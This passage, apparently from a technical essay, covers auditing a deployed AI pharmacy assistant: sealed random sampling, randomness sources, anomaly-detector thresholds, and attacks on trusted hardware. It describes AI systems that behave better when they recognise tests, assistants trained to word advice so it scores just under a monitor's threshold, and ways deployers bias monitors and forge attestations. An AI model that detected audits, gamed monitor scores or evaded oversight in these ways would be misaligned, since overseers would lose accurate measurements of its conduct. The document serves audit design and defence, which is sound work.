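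Other states held similar draws in November 2026. According to *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026), ten employees of the Pennsylvania Department of State rolled dice on a livestream to select batches of ballots from the governor's race. Texas also livestreamed its dice rolls, for the first statewide audit under a 2021 law, as Houston Public Media reported in *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). Because Pennsylvania's own staff rolled the dice, the livestream has to provide the check on the draw that Colorado gets from members of the public taking part.

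Election audits differ from an AI audit mainly in their use of paper. A county cannot easily rewrite a sealed box of ballots after the dice are rolled, whereas the pharmacy could edit a transcript in seconds. Paper records can still be missing, however. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) assumes that the manifest is correct and leaves others to check it. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) assigns that check to a separate compliance audit, which examines the number of ballots, the lists of voters, the physical security and the records of who handled the boxes.

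### When the draw has to stay secret

A public draw is safe for past conversations because the assistant can no longer change its advice. A public draw can also work during the audited period if the choice of whether to review a conversation can wait until just after the reply. The software would lock the record, and the next beacon value would determine whether the transcript goes to review. The pharmacy could then delete the medical details from the other 99% of transcripts within seconds.

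Sometimes the sample has to be drawn before the assistant acts. For example, the auditor may want a copy of a stock database as it stood just before the assistant placed an order. She may also want to send test conversations. In both cases, the system must not be able to detect which interactions she will examine.

The formula that deVadoss published in October 2026 for test traffic, r(1 − de), is a weighted average. The system recognises a share d of the tests and fails those with probability r(1 − e), and it fails the others at its true rate r:

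d × r(1 − e) + (1 − d) × r = r(1 − de).

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant breaks the rule in 5% of real conversations, recognises 80% of the auditor's tests and breaks the rule 90% less often when it does. Out of 1,000 tests, it recognises 800 and breaks the rule in 0.5% of those, or four. It breaks the rule in 5% of the other 200, or ten. The auditor finds 14 violations and reports a rate of 1.4%, less than a third of the true rate. Running more tests would make her more confident in her estimate without correcting it.

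In a sealed audit, the auditor examines real traffic. Before the first conversation of the period, she picks n of the expected N conversations at random, writes down their positions, and publishes a commitment to the list. After the system has replied, an independent reviewer judges the conversations on the list. The auditor then opens the commitment so that others can check that she kept to the list.

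The proof that this works is short. The system acts only on what it has seen so far and on public information, neither of which reveals the list. Whether a conversation fails is therefore independent of whether it is on the list, and so

P(fails | on the list) = P(fails and on the list) / P(on the list) = P(fails).

On average, the auditor measures the true 5%. The commitment also prevents the auditor from changing which conversations are on the list after seeing the results.

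deVadoss then calculated how often a system would wrongly pass. In his test, the limit is a 5% failure rate, the auditor examines 400 interactions, and the system passes with 11 failures or fewer. A system that fails at least 5% of the time should pass no more than 2.5% of the time. The calculations assume that a system cuts its failures by 60% whenever it recognises the audit.

| True failure rate | Wrongly passes a sealed audit | Wrongly passes if it recognises half the tests | Wrongly passes if it recognises all the tests |
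|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

The pharmacy's assistant, with its measured rate of 1.4%, would pass the same test about 99% of the time.

A sealed sample can also be used to score the certifier's estimate of the system's failure rate. Suppose she states a rate q beforehand and receives a penalty of (q − outcome)² for each sampled interaction, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the true rate is r, her expected penalty per interaction is r(1 − r) + (q − r)², which is lowest when q = r. If the sampled traffic were recognisable, the same rule would reward her for stating 1.4%.

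All this evidence is synthetic. The table comes from exact calculation with invented failure and recognition rates, and deVadoss tested no language model or working product. He cites research in which language models behaved differently when they inferred they were being tested, but his own figures don't measure how often that happens in real audits. As a next step, he proposes giving a real software agent access to clues about which tasks are in the audit and measuring how far the two methods then diverge.

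The proof requires an independent reviewer, and it also requires that the system receive no sign of the review before it acts. For instance, if the pharmacy's server copied a database only for conversations on the list, the assistant might notice the delay. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that a leaked draw biases the estimated violation rate, and that a higher sampling rate does not make the estimate valid again.

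### Three sources of randomness

An auditor can draw the sample using a public randomness beacon, a secret key inside the protected boundary, or a secret list of her own.

| Source | Who could predict the draw | Who could bias it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public beacon | Enough colluding operators before the value appears, and everyone afterwards | A deployer that hides repeated attempts, or gets every required server to backdate its file | Interactions that have ended and whose records the deployer can no longer change |
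| Secret key inside the boundary | Anyone who extracts the key | A deployer that can restart the software or restore an old copy without detection | Live audits, if the hardware holds |
| Secret list that the auditor commits to | The auditor and anyone who obtains the list from her | The auditor, if she picks the list instead of drawing it | Live audits, if the auditor can keep a secret |

The operators of drand, the public beacon, each hold part of a key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each value. According to drand's *Cryptography*, that minimum is one more than the number of operators the design assumes could be dishonest. A smaller group can't learn any value early, but a group that reaches the minimum could calculate future values. It could not change them, because each round has only one valid value. A dishonest deployer who knew the values in advance could still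 try different versions of its file until it found one with a clean sample.

The US standards agency NIST runs a randomness beacon by itself. Its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* project aims to prevent auditors from biasing their selections and those being audited from learning the selections in advance. The beacon issues a signed, time-stamped value about once a minute and links the values in a hash chain. The chain would not expose an employee who saw a value before its release. The project's format lets users combine several beacons, which reduces their dependence on any one operator.

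Karamuk and colleagues rule out RANDAO, the Ethereum blockchain's public source of random numbers, because the participants who contribute last in each cycle can bias the result.

If the secret key for the draw stays inside the boundary, nobody outside can tell in advance which conversations will be reviewed. The auditor can check the draw later if the software signs a commitment to the key at the start of the period and reveals the key at the end.

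The pharmacy might bias this draw without extracting the key. It stores and forwards the encrypted transcripts, so it learns after each reply whether the software selected that conversation. If it could then restore an old copy of the software's state, it could run the day again and assign harmless conversations to the record numbers it had already seen selected, because the same secret and record number would give the same result. A monotonic counter would expose the rollback. The auditor also has to reject any new key that the software creates during the period without a good explanation. Otherwise, the pharmacy could discard a key after seeing its selections and draw again.

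**The auditor's list.** This source needs no special hardware, but the auditor's staff must keep it secret. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (SEC, 2019) describes a leak of such a list. KPMG audits companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of those audits. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined. KPMG then hired a PCAOB employee, who brought the confidential list of audits due for inspection in 2015.

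Staff apparently didn't change the audit files after getting that list, because KPMG had already locked all but two of them under its own policy. They could still use the list to prepare their answers to the inspectors. In 2016 senior staff obtained the new list and had colleagues revise files for audits on it after KPMG had issued the audit reports. The firm's inspection results improved substantially. Senior staff obtained the list again in 2017, but others at the firm reported them before anyone could change the files.

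KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, as the SEC announced in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB had chosen the audits by its own analysis and not at random, but a leaked random list would have been just as useful to KPMG. The contrast between 2015 and 2016 also shows the value of locking the records first. KPMG could do less with the list when the files were locked, though its staff could still rehearse.

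Even with a commitment, the auditor could deliberately list quiet Sunday mornings to favour the pharmacy instead of drawing her list at random. To rule this out, she could commit to a secret number instead, and a public formula would combine it with the next beacon value to produce the list. She couldn't choose the list, because the beacon value would not yet exist when she committed, and the pharmacy couldn't predict the list without her number. At the end of the period, she would reveal the number so that anyone could repeat the draw. She could still leak it before then, so the pharmacy's signed records should reach her, or another outside party, as each conversation ends.

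## Setting and protecting the anomaly thresholds

An auditor who relies on random sampling will probably miss rare violations, so she may also want a detector to flag unusual conversations. The deployer could then raise the detector's threshold slightly so that fewer violations reach the reviewer, while every signature, record number and random draw still passes its check.

### Turning a conversation into a score

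The pharmacy's detector could be a second language model that reads each conversation and rates how suspicious the assistant's reply is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The monitors' scores run from 1 to 10, and each is the average of several ratings.

The score depends heavily on what the monitor judges. In some of the transcripts, the attack came from a tool's output, such as an email containing instructions for the agent. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored a harmful transcript higher than a harmless one about 99% of the time. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so only 52% of the time, little better than chance, and no threshold can make up for scores that don't separate the two groups.

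To set a threshold, the auditor needs reference data and a false-alarm budget. The reference data is a set of conversations that a reviewer has confirmed are harmless, and the budget is the share of harmless conversations that the auditor is willing to see flagged. With 10,000 reference conversations and a budget of 1%, she takes the 100th highest anomaly score as the threshold.

This works if a new harmless conversation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Adding it to the other 10,000 makes 10,001 places, and it scores above the threshold only if it lands in the top 100, which has a probability of about 1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that the reference and live conversations must be exchangeable, which means that only chance separates a harmless live conversation from the ones in the reference set. The scoring rule must also stay fixed while the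 software scores both sets. Even then, the guarantee limits only false alarms, not the number of violations that score below the threshold.

The right false-alarm budget depends on how much the reviewer can read. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a budget of one in 1,000, and calculates that a detector with a new score every ten seconds would raise a false alarm about once every three hours. Pramod and colleagues treat the budget as a fixed limit and look for the threshold that catches the most harm within it. Some of their monitors had no usable threshold at a given budget, which can happen when scores are coarse. If 3% of harmless conversations get the top score of 10, the monitor has to flag at least 3% of them or flag nothing.

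### TERMon, a detector for small devices

Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built TERMon, a hardware detector for AI models on edge devices such as industrial sensors and medical equipment. It does not monitor large language models. They tested it on an image classifier with about 600,000 parameters that sorts small pictures into ten classes.

TERMon takes eight measurements for each picture. Two describe the picture's pixel values, three describe activity inside the model, and three describe how confident the model is in its answer. Sateesan and Dushku first ran the undamaged model on 50,000 pictures to find the normal range of each measurement for each class. TERMon flags a picture if any of the eight falls outside its range. To keep false alarms near 1%, each measurement is allowed an eighth of that rate, split between the two ends of its range, so the range runs from the 0.0625th to the 99.9375th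 percentile.

The researchers then damaged the model by flipping random bits in its stored weights, and also gave the undamaged model unfamiliar and manipulated pictures.

| Test | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model, ordinary pictures | 1.03% |
| Damaged model, accuracy unchanged | 1.0–1.1% |
| Damaged model, accuracy down by 50 to 74 percentage points | 66.5–100% |
| Photographs of house numbers, a subject outside the model's training | 13.6% |
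| Pictures altered to fool the model, by a method called PGD | 16.1% |
| Pictures altered to fool the model, by a method called FGSM | 1.3% |

TERMon therefore detects serious damage to the model well but strange or hostile inputs poorly. The evidence on damage is weaker than it looks, because the 18 damaged models in this test came from only three sequences of accumulating bit flips.

Damage lasts, so TERMon has several chances to detect it. It raises an alarm when it flags at least two of the last three pictures. If it flags each picture independently with probability p, the probability of an alarm is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is about 0.03% for the undamaged model and 74% for the harmful damage that was hardest to detect.

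Spacing the thresholds evenly, instead of placing them at the edges of the normal ranges, reduced detection of one kind of damage from 66.6% to 2.0%. A detector can also have a good overall score but perform poorly at a particular threshold. One measure of the model's uncertainty ranked an unfamiliar picture above a familiar one 84% of the time, yet it caught only 2.8% of unfamiliar pictures when false alarms were limited to 1%. An auditor should therefore check how many violations a detector catches at the threshold in use.

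### What the deployer gains by raising the threshold

Suppose the pharmacy can choose between two thresholds for its 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are violations. The scores are invented, and the reviewer takes three minutes per conversation.

| | Threshold of 0.60 | Threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 (1%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Violations flagged | 80 | 40 |
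| Violations missed | 20 | 60 |
| Total to review | 1,079 | 140 |
| Reviewer's time | 54 hours | 7 hours |
| Share of flags that are violations | 7% | 29% |

The conversation about halving a tablet scored 0.62, so the reviewer reads it only at the first threshold. By moving the threshold, the pharmacy halves the violations the detector finds and saves 47 hours of review. It could even present the change as an improvement, since a much larger share of the flags are now correct.

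U.S. Bank did something similar with software that flagged possible money laundering, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, penalised the bank for its monitoring. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the software ran 22 detection rules, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. The caps allowed it to employ fewer investigators. A cap works like a threshold that rises whenever suspicious activity increases.

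The bank had good evidence that it was missing suspicious activity. Its staff regularly investigated a sample of cases just below the thresholds, and in November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of these had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests.

Officials also hid the caps from the bank's main regulator, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018). When the bank later re-examined six months of activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 reports. Its parent company accepted responsibility and agreed to a $528 million penalty. The bank owed FinCEN another $70 million, and FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

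Limited staff can justify a limit on alerts. U.S. Bank's offence was to conceal its limits and to keep them after its own tests showed the damage they caused.

### Adding a random draw below the threshold

The bank's 50% applied only to cases just below the limits. To estimate how many violations a detector misses overall, an auditor needs a random sample of all the cases it didn't flag.

Suppose the pharmacy's software also draws 1% of the unflagged conversations. At a threshold of 0.60 that adds 989 conversations to the reviewer's pile. The detector has missed 20 violations, and the chance that the draw includes at least one is

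1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

At a threshold of 0.80, the detector misses 60 violations and the chance rises to 45%. The draw partly makes up for the higher threshold, but the reviewer still finds only about 41 violations in total on average, instead of 80.

The draw is more useful for estimating the overall rate. The auditor can't simply add up the violations from both sources, because she saw every flagged conversation but only one in 100 of the others. She has to weight each violation by 1 divided by its probability of review. A flagged violation counts once, and a violation from the 1% draw counts 100 times:

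estimated total = violations among the flags + 100 × violations in the draw.

With the threshold at 0.60, the estimate has these possible values:

| Violations in the draw | Probability | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 80 |
| One | 17% | 180 |
| Two or more | 2% | 280 or more |

These estimates average to the true total of 100, though no single one equals it. The draw contains 0.2 violations on average, so the average estimate is 80 + 100 × 0.2 = 100. At a threshold of 0.80, it is 40 + 100 × 0.6, also 100. The pharmacy therefore cannot bias the estimate by moving the threshold, as long as the draw is made from all the unflagged conversations and ignores their scores.

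Raising the threshold makes the estimate less precise. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is about 44 violations at a threshold of 0.60 and 77 at 0.80. With a 1% random sample and no detector, it would be higher still, at 99. If the random sample of unflagged conversations contains no violations, the auditor should report that the pharmacy had at least 80 violations and that, at 95% confidence, the unflagged conversations could contain up to about 300 more.

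### Approving and installing a threshold

Whoever supplies the reference data strongly influences the threshold. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a baseline of normal behaviour has to be specific to each deployment. The auditor therefore can't calibrate the pharmacy's detector on a bank's chats, but only the pharmacy has a large supply of the pharmacy's chats. The protected software could draw the reference set at random from the signed records, so that the pharmacy doesn't select it, and an independent reviewer could remove any violations.

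Chu also points out that nobody can calibrate an anomaly scorer without known bad cases. The auditor therefore needs a second set of conversations that contain violations, including some that she doesn't show the pharmacy.

A higher threshold can suppress correct detections along with false alarms, so anyone approving one should first see how many of each it would remove. For the same reason, *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026) tests possible thresholds for industrial network traffic on both harmless variations and real attacks. For the pharmacy, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 would remove 899 false alarms, but the system would also stop flagging 40 violations.

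The person who checks these figures should not also run the detector. In 2010 U.S. Bank's regulator found that the employee who had validated the bank's monitoring software was also the person mainly responsible for it. The bank still did not arrange an independent validation.

An approved threshold can be stored in the program or in a separate settings file. If it is in the program, the measurement covers it, but even a small adjustment requires a new build, a new reference value and a way to transfer the sealed state.

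A signed settings file is more practical. The program contains the auditor's public key and accepts only files that carry her signature. Each file could contain:

- a version number and the threshold;
- hashes of the detector and the reference data;
- the version of the AI model it applies to;
- a start date and an expiry date.

The software adds the threshold file's hash to a hardware register and writes the file's version number in each conversation's record. It must also use a rollback counter to reject older files, which might contain a higher threshold.

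The file also has to fix any other setting that can change a score. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested three monitor models that write out hidden reasoning before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. His software had been replacing empty answers with a default score. If the pharmacy's detector did the same and the default was low, the pharmacy could switch off flagging by lowering the token limit, without changing the 0.60 threshold.

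### Updates, expiry and emergencies

Detectors need updates as products, customers and models change. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a useful way to update the rules that decide what a company's AI agents may do. A new rule can first run in shadow mode, where the software records what the rule would have decided without acting on it. Staff can compare the old and new decisions case by case before activating the new rule. Each decision includes a hash of the rules in force, so an auditor can later repeat the decision under those same rules.

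The auditor could apply the same procedure to a threshold. Before approving a move to 0.80, she would get a list of the 939 conversations that the pharmacy's detector would no longer flag, and she could have a sample of them reviewed.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adds a fixed test for accepting an update to a safety classifier. When an alarm shows that traffic has changed, the deployer labels a fresh set of examples. It tests each update on examples not used to make it, and accepts the update only if the share of harm caught and the share of harmless traffic blocked both stay within limits it set beforehand. If no update passes, the deployer labels more examples, up to a fixed budget, and then has to retrain the underlying classifier.

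In that procedure the deployer does its own checking, which isn't good enough for an audit. The auditor would have to set the limits and hold the test examples. She should also compare each update with the first approved version, because small losses add up. If each update is allowed to catch two percentage points less than the one before, ten updates can take the detector from catching 80% of violations to catching 60%.

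An expiry date forces someone to review the threshold. But if the software stopped flagging when the file expired, the pharmacy would benefit from delay. The software could instead keep the old threshold and sample more conversations at random until a new file arrives, which would give the pharmacy a reason to hurry.

Emergencies are harder to handle. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a common blood-pressure drug and thousands of customers ask the pharmacy about it. The detector flags 10,000 of these conversations because they are unlike any it has processed before, and checking them would take the reviewer 500 hours. The pharmacy needs a higher threshold that day but may be unable to reach the auditor.

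The settings file could let the pharmacy raise the threshold on its own for up to three days, if the software notifies the auditor. The software would still score every conversation and keep the encrypted transcripts. The auditor could then list every conversation that the old threshold would have flagged and sample from that list.

Lowering the threshold can do damage too. If the pharmacy lowered it until the software flagged 20,000 conversations, a reviewer with 50 hours could read only one in 20 of them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes letting regulators tighten thresholds without the vendor's cooperation once they detect gaming. A regulator that does so will need enough reviewers to handle the extra flags.

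### How a threshold can fail when nobody touches it

The pharmacy can raise the threshold without changing the rule that sets it. Suppose the auditor has fixed the false-alarm budget at 1%, and the pharmacy supplies the 10,000 reference conversations. In an unmanipulated set, 100 score above 0.60 and ten score above 0.80. The pharmacy then adds 91 genuine, harmless conversations that score above 0.80, such as messages in slang or questions about rare diseases. Now 101 of the 10,091 conversations, or 1%, score above 0.80, so the rule sets the threshold at about 0.80 and the detector catches 40 violations instead of 80.

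The auditor could notice this from the number of flags. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, she expects about 1,000 false alarms, but the software flags only 140 conversations. With a shortfall this large, she should examine the reference set.

A mismatch can also arise by accident. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that thresholds set to flag 1% of one collection of harmless chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. A pharmacy that got more than twice the expected number of false alarms would have a genuine reason to ask for a higher threshold.

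An update to the AI model can break a detector that reads the model's internal representation of a text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates by adding small random changes to these representations. Their toxic-comment detector originally ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 85% of the time. After a change equivalent to a rotation of about one degree, it did no better than chance. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so a check on confidence alone might have missed the failure.

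The changes were artificial, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently. The experiment is still a good reason to tie each approved threshold to one model version and retest the detector after every update.

Gradual change is difficult to catch because no single step looks unusual. Suppose the pharmacy recalibrates its detector each month on the previous month's conversations, and the assistant gives dose advice slightly more freely each month. By the end of the year, such advice is normal in the reference data, so the detector no longer flags it. In experiments with artificial drift, *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that detectors which monitor an agent's prediction errors can absorb some kinds of drift without raising an alarm. The paper recommends monitoring from outside.

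An older study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), is more encouraging. It tested whether a series of small steps could mislead detectors that keep learning from live data. Small manipulations succeeded, but larger ones either triggered an alert along the way or made the detector fail on a clean validation sample. The auditor can use the same safeguard by running a fixed set of harmless conversations and known violations through the detector every month.

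She can also compare live scores with a reference that never changes. Leong uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_live(x) − F_reference(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 99% of the reference scores are at or below 0.60 but only 90% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.09. An alarm sounds when D exceeds a limit that Leong sets by running the test on streams with no change.

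With a window of 100 scores, this method detected 86.8% of the changes in his experiments, after an average of about 40 new scores. But the changes were easy to detect because he mostly replaced harmless messages with harmful ones. On varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless he recalibrated the test on similar traffic. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so someone still has to label conversations to find out whether the detector has become less accurate.

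### What proof that a detector ran establishes

All these safeguards rely on the deployer running the approved detector. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users check this for individual replies. In their design, an open-source guardrail (a program that screens what an AI agent does or says) runs in a trusted execution environment, and the developer's private agent runs under its control. Each attestation includes a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply.

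When the researchers changed the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the reply, the check correctly failed every time. The TEE made the system take 34% longer on average. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic server, mostly because the whole guardrail had to fit in protected memory.

As with KNOX, a valid proof shows which program judged the reply but not whether the program judged it correctly. In the test on toxic chats, the guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged as unsafe were safe. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the method as proof of safety.

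The prototype also used outside services to run Llama Guard and the agent's own model. The attestation covers the program that sent the request, but the user has to trust that the service ran the right model.

In the pharmacy audit, a proof of this kind would confirm that the approved detector scored the advice to halve a tablet at 0.62 and compared that score with the threshold. The proof would be equally valid whether the threshold was 0.60, 0.80 or 0.99. The auditor would also learn nothing from it about conversations for which nobody requested a proof.

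### Should the threshold be secret?

Proof-of-Guardrail needs open-source code so that users can check the measurement. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this also lets a dishonest developer study the guardrail and find wording that gets past it. The pharmacy could similarly train its assistant to phrase dose advice so that it scores 0.59.

The main argument for keeping the thresholds secret is that attackers who knew a detector's decision rule have repeatedly evaded it, as Sateesan and Dushku note. They excluded such attackers from their tests of TERMon and left "protected or keyed thresholds" to future work.

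Hiding only the threshold achieves little, however. If the pharmacy has a copy of the detector, it can train the assistant to get the lowest possible scores without knowing where the threshold is. If it can also send test conversations and see which ones the software flags, it can work out the threshold. Each test can halve the range of possible values, so ten tests narrow it from 1 to about 0.001. Even if the pharmacy learns only the total number of flags, it can score all its conversations, sort them and count down 1,079 places from the top to find roughly where the threshold is.

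Keeping the threshold secret therefore requires keeping the detector and its flags secret too. The software could send the auditor an encrypted file of the same size for every conversation. Some files would contain the transcript and the rest random data, so the pharmacy couldn't tell which transcripts she received. She would still reveal something whenever she asked about a particular case.

Secrecy also has a drawback for honest deployers. Suppose the detector gives high scores to conversations in Polish because its reference data is almost entirely in English. The pharmacy would receive complaints about its Polish service but could not show that the threshold was to blame. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system instead shows operators which rules and evidence led to a decision and what would have changed it. That information makes a decision easier to contest but also easier to game.

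Random draws can reduce the benefit of aiming just below a public threshold. Suppose the pharmacy trains its assistant so that the 80 violations the detector used to catch now score between 0.50 and 0.60, a band that also contains 1,920 harmless conversations. A 1% draw has a 55% chance of including at least one of the 80. If the software draws 10% of the conversations in that band, the reviewer has about 200 to read, and the chance rises to over 99.9%. The auditor then counts each violation found in the band's sample as 10 in her estimate. The pharmacy could respond by aiming for still lower scores, but that may be harder to achieve, and the 1% draw would still cover those conversations.

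### Committing to the threshold and revealing it later

As a compromise, the auditor can keep the threshold secret during the audited period and reveal it afterwards. Before the period starts, the auditor chooses a threshold, publishes a commitment to it and sends the encrypted number to the protected software. The commitment needs a salt, because otherwise the pharmacy could find the threshold by testing all 101 possible values between 0.00 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01. When the period ends, the auditor reveals the threshold and the salt. The pharmacy can then use the threshold and the scores in the signed records to check that the software flagged the right conversations.

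This prevents the auditor from changing the threshold after seeing the results. It also lets the pharmacy contest the threshold, but only after the reviewer has acted on the flags. If the auditor has already imposed a penalty, she would need a way to withdraw it.

The commitment does not show that the threshold was sensible, since an auditor could commit to a threshold of 0.99 and keep to it. To prevent this, she could publish the false-alarm budget and the calibration method in advance and keep only the resulting number secret. But the more she publishes about the method and the reference data, the more accurately the pharmacy can estimate that number.

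Each time the auditor reveals a threshold, the next one becomes easier to guess. If the auditor used 0.60 in October, the pharmacy will expect a similar threshold in November. The auditor could pick each month's threshold at random from a range, say 0.50 to 0.70, but if the pharmacy learned the range, it could train its assistant to stay below 0.50. The auditor would still need random sampling to find those violations.

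## Where the hardware protection fails

Engineers designed TEEs mainly for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. The hardware protects a customer's data from the company's software and administrators, but the company has to secure the hardware itself with guards and locked doors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that server TEEs "rely on the operator for physical security". In an audit, the operator is the party under suspicion, and if the pharmacy owns the server that runs the audit software, it can open the case whenever it likes.

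Attestation identifies the chip and the code but not who has the machine, so it doesn't solve this problem. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that users need separate evidence of who controls the hardware and whether it is safe from tampering.

The audit software has to keep the threshold and the draw secret, and it has to sign authentic records. These guarantees can fail in seven ways:

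| Failure | Secret threshold and draw | Authentic records | Would the auditor notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack on memory | Lost | Lost if the deployer reads the signing key or changes the memory | Not from attestation |
| Side channel | May leak | Safe unless the signing key leaks | Probably not |
| Firmware flaw | Lost if the host can read memory | Lost if the host can change memory or forge attestations | Only if the flaw is known and the attestation shows the true firmware version |
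| Stolen attestation key | Lost, because the software can run unprotected | Lost | Only if she knows which chips to expect |
| False input or clock | Usually safe | The signatures are valid but the contents mislead | Only by checking an outside source |
| Denial of service | Safe | Old records are safe if she has copies, but new ones are missing | Yes, but not the reason |
| Dishonest or coerced hardware maker | Lost | Lost | No |

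### Three cheap attacks on memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use a small device fitted inside a server. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes the first. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the second, Battering RAM. The third, TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended WireTap to newer servers.

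| Attack | Affected products | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes | Steals an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Reads and changes protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | Steals an attestation key on Intel, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

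The low prices matter because many people had assumed such attacks needed a specialist laboratory. Chuang and colleagues trace a cost estimate of about $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. RAND's guide for organisations that use AI, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, still repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

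With Battering RAM, the pharmacy could read the draw secret on the first of the month and work out which record numbers the reviewer will see. It could also read or change the secret threshold. The auditor would get valid attestations throughout, because the device passes "all trust checks" at startup, according to its inventors' website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The AMD result in TEE.fail is just as serious for an audit, because Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine, and the audit software signs its records with a key of that kind.

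The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as faults in their products. Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access. It recommends an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but doesn't claim that this mode protects against attacks that only read memory. Intel kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations.

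According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so the servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers used stronger encryption that resisted these attacks, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers. An audit program that holds only a key, a counter and a threshold might fit in 512 megabytes, but a large language model would not.

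Some parts of the audit would still work after an attack on memory. The pharmacy can't change records that the auditor already holds, and it gains nothing by reading the draw secret if the draw uses a public randomness beacon. This is a good reason to send records to the auditor promptly and to keep as few secrets as possible on the deployer's machine.

### Why one stolen key casts doubt on other machines

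An attestation key is more valuable than the contents of any single server. Suppose the pharmacy buys a second-hand server and extracts its attestation key. It then runs an altered logger, which drops all dose advice, on an unprotected computer. When the auditor sends her nonce, the pharmacy writes a statement containing the nonce, the approved measurement and its own public key, and signs it with the extracted key. The certificates lead back to Intel and the measurement matches, so the auditor accepts every record that the altered logger signs.

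Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of forgery using a key from an Intel machine with the highest trust status. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a statement from a different computer while running their own work without TEE protection.

Suppose a second pharmacy has never tampered with its servers. Its records come with the same kind of evidence as the forged ones, so an auditor who relies on that evidence alone can't tell the two pharmacies apart. She also doesn't know when the theft happened, so she has to doubt older records unless she received them, or a commitment to them, when they were made.

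The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip's identifier, so the forged statement carries the identifier of the second-hand server. An auditor with a list of the pharmacy's real chips would reject the statement, but standard attestation doesn't require such a list.

### Attacks that need no screwdriver

A side channel leaks information through the way a program runs, such as its timing or its use of memory. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) studies side channels in Intel's TDX and notes that most deployments exclude them from their threat models. In one test, the host recovered users' prompts to a language model by tracing which parts of memory the software used.

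For an audit, the worst leak would be the result of the draw. Suppose the software uses memory differently when it selects a conversation, and does so before it has saved the record. The pharmacy could notice the difference and cut the power. After the restart, the next conversation would get the same record number and the same place in the sample. The auditor would see that the machine had restarted, but not that a violation had disappeared. The software can prevent this by sending the signed record to the auditor before it makes the draw.

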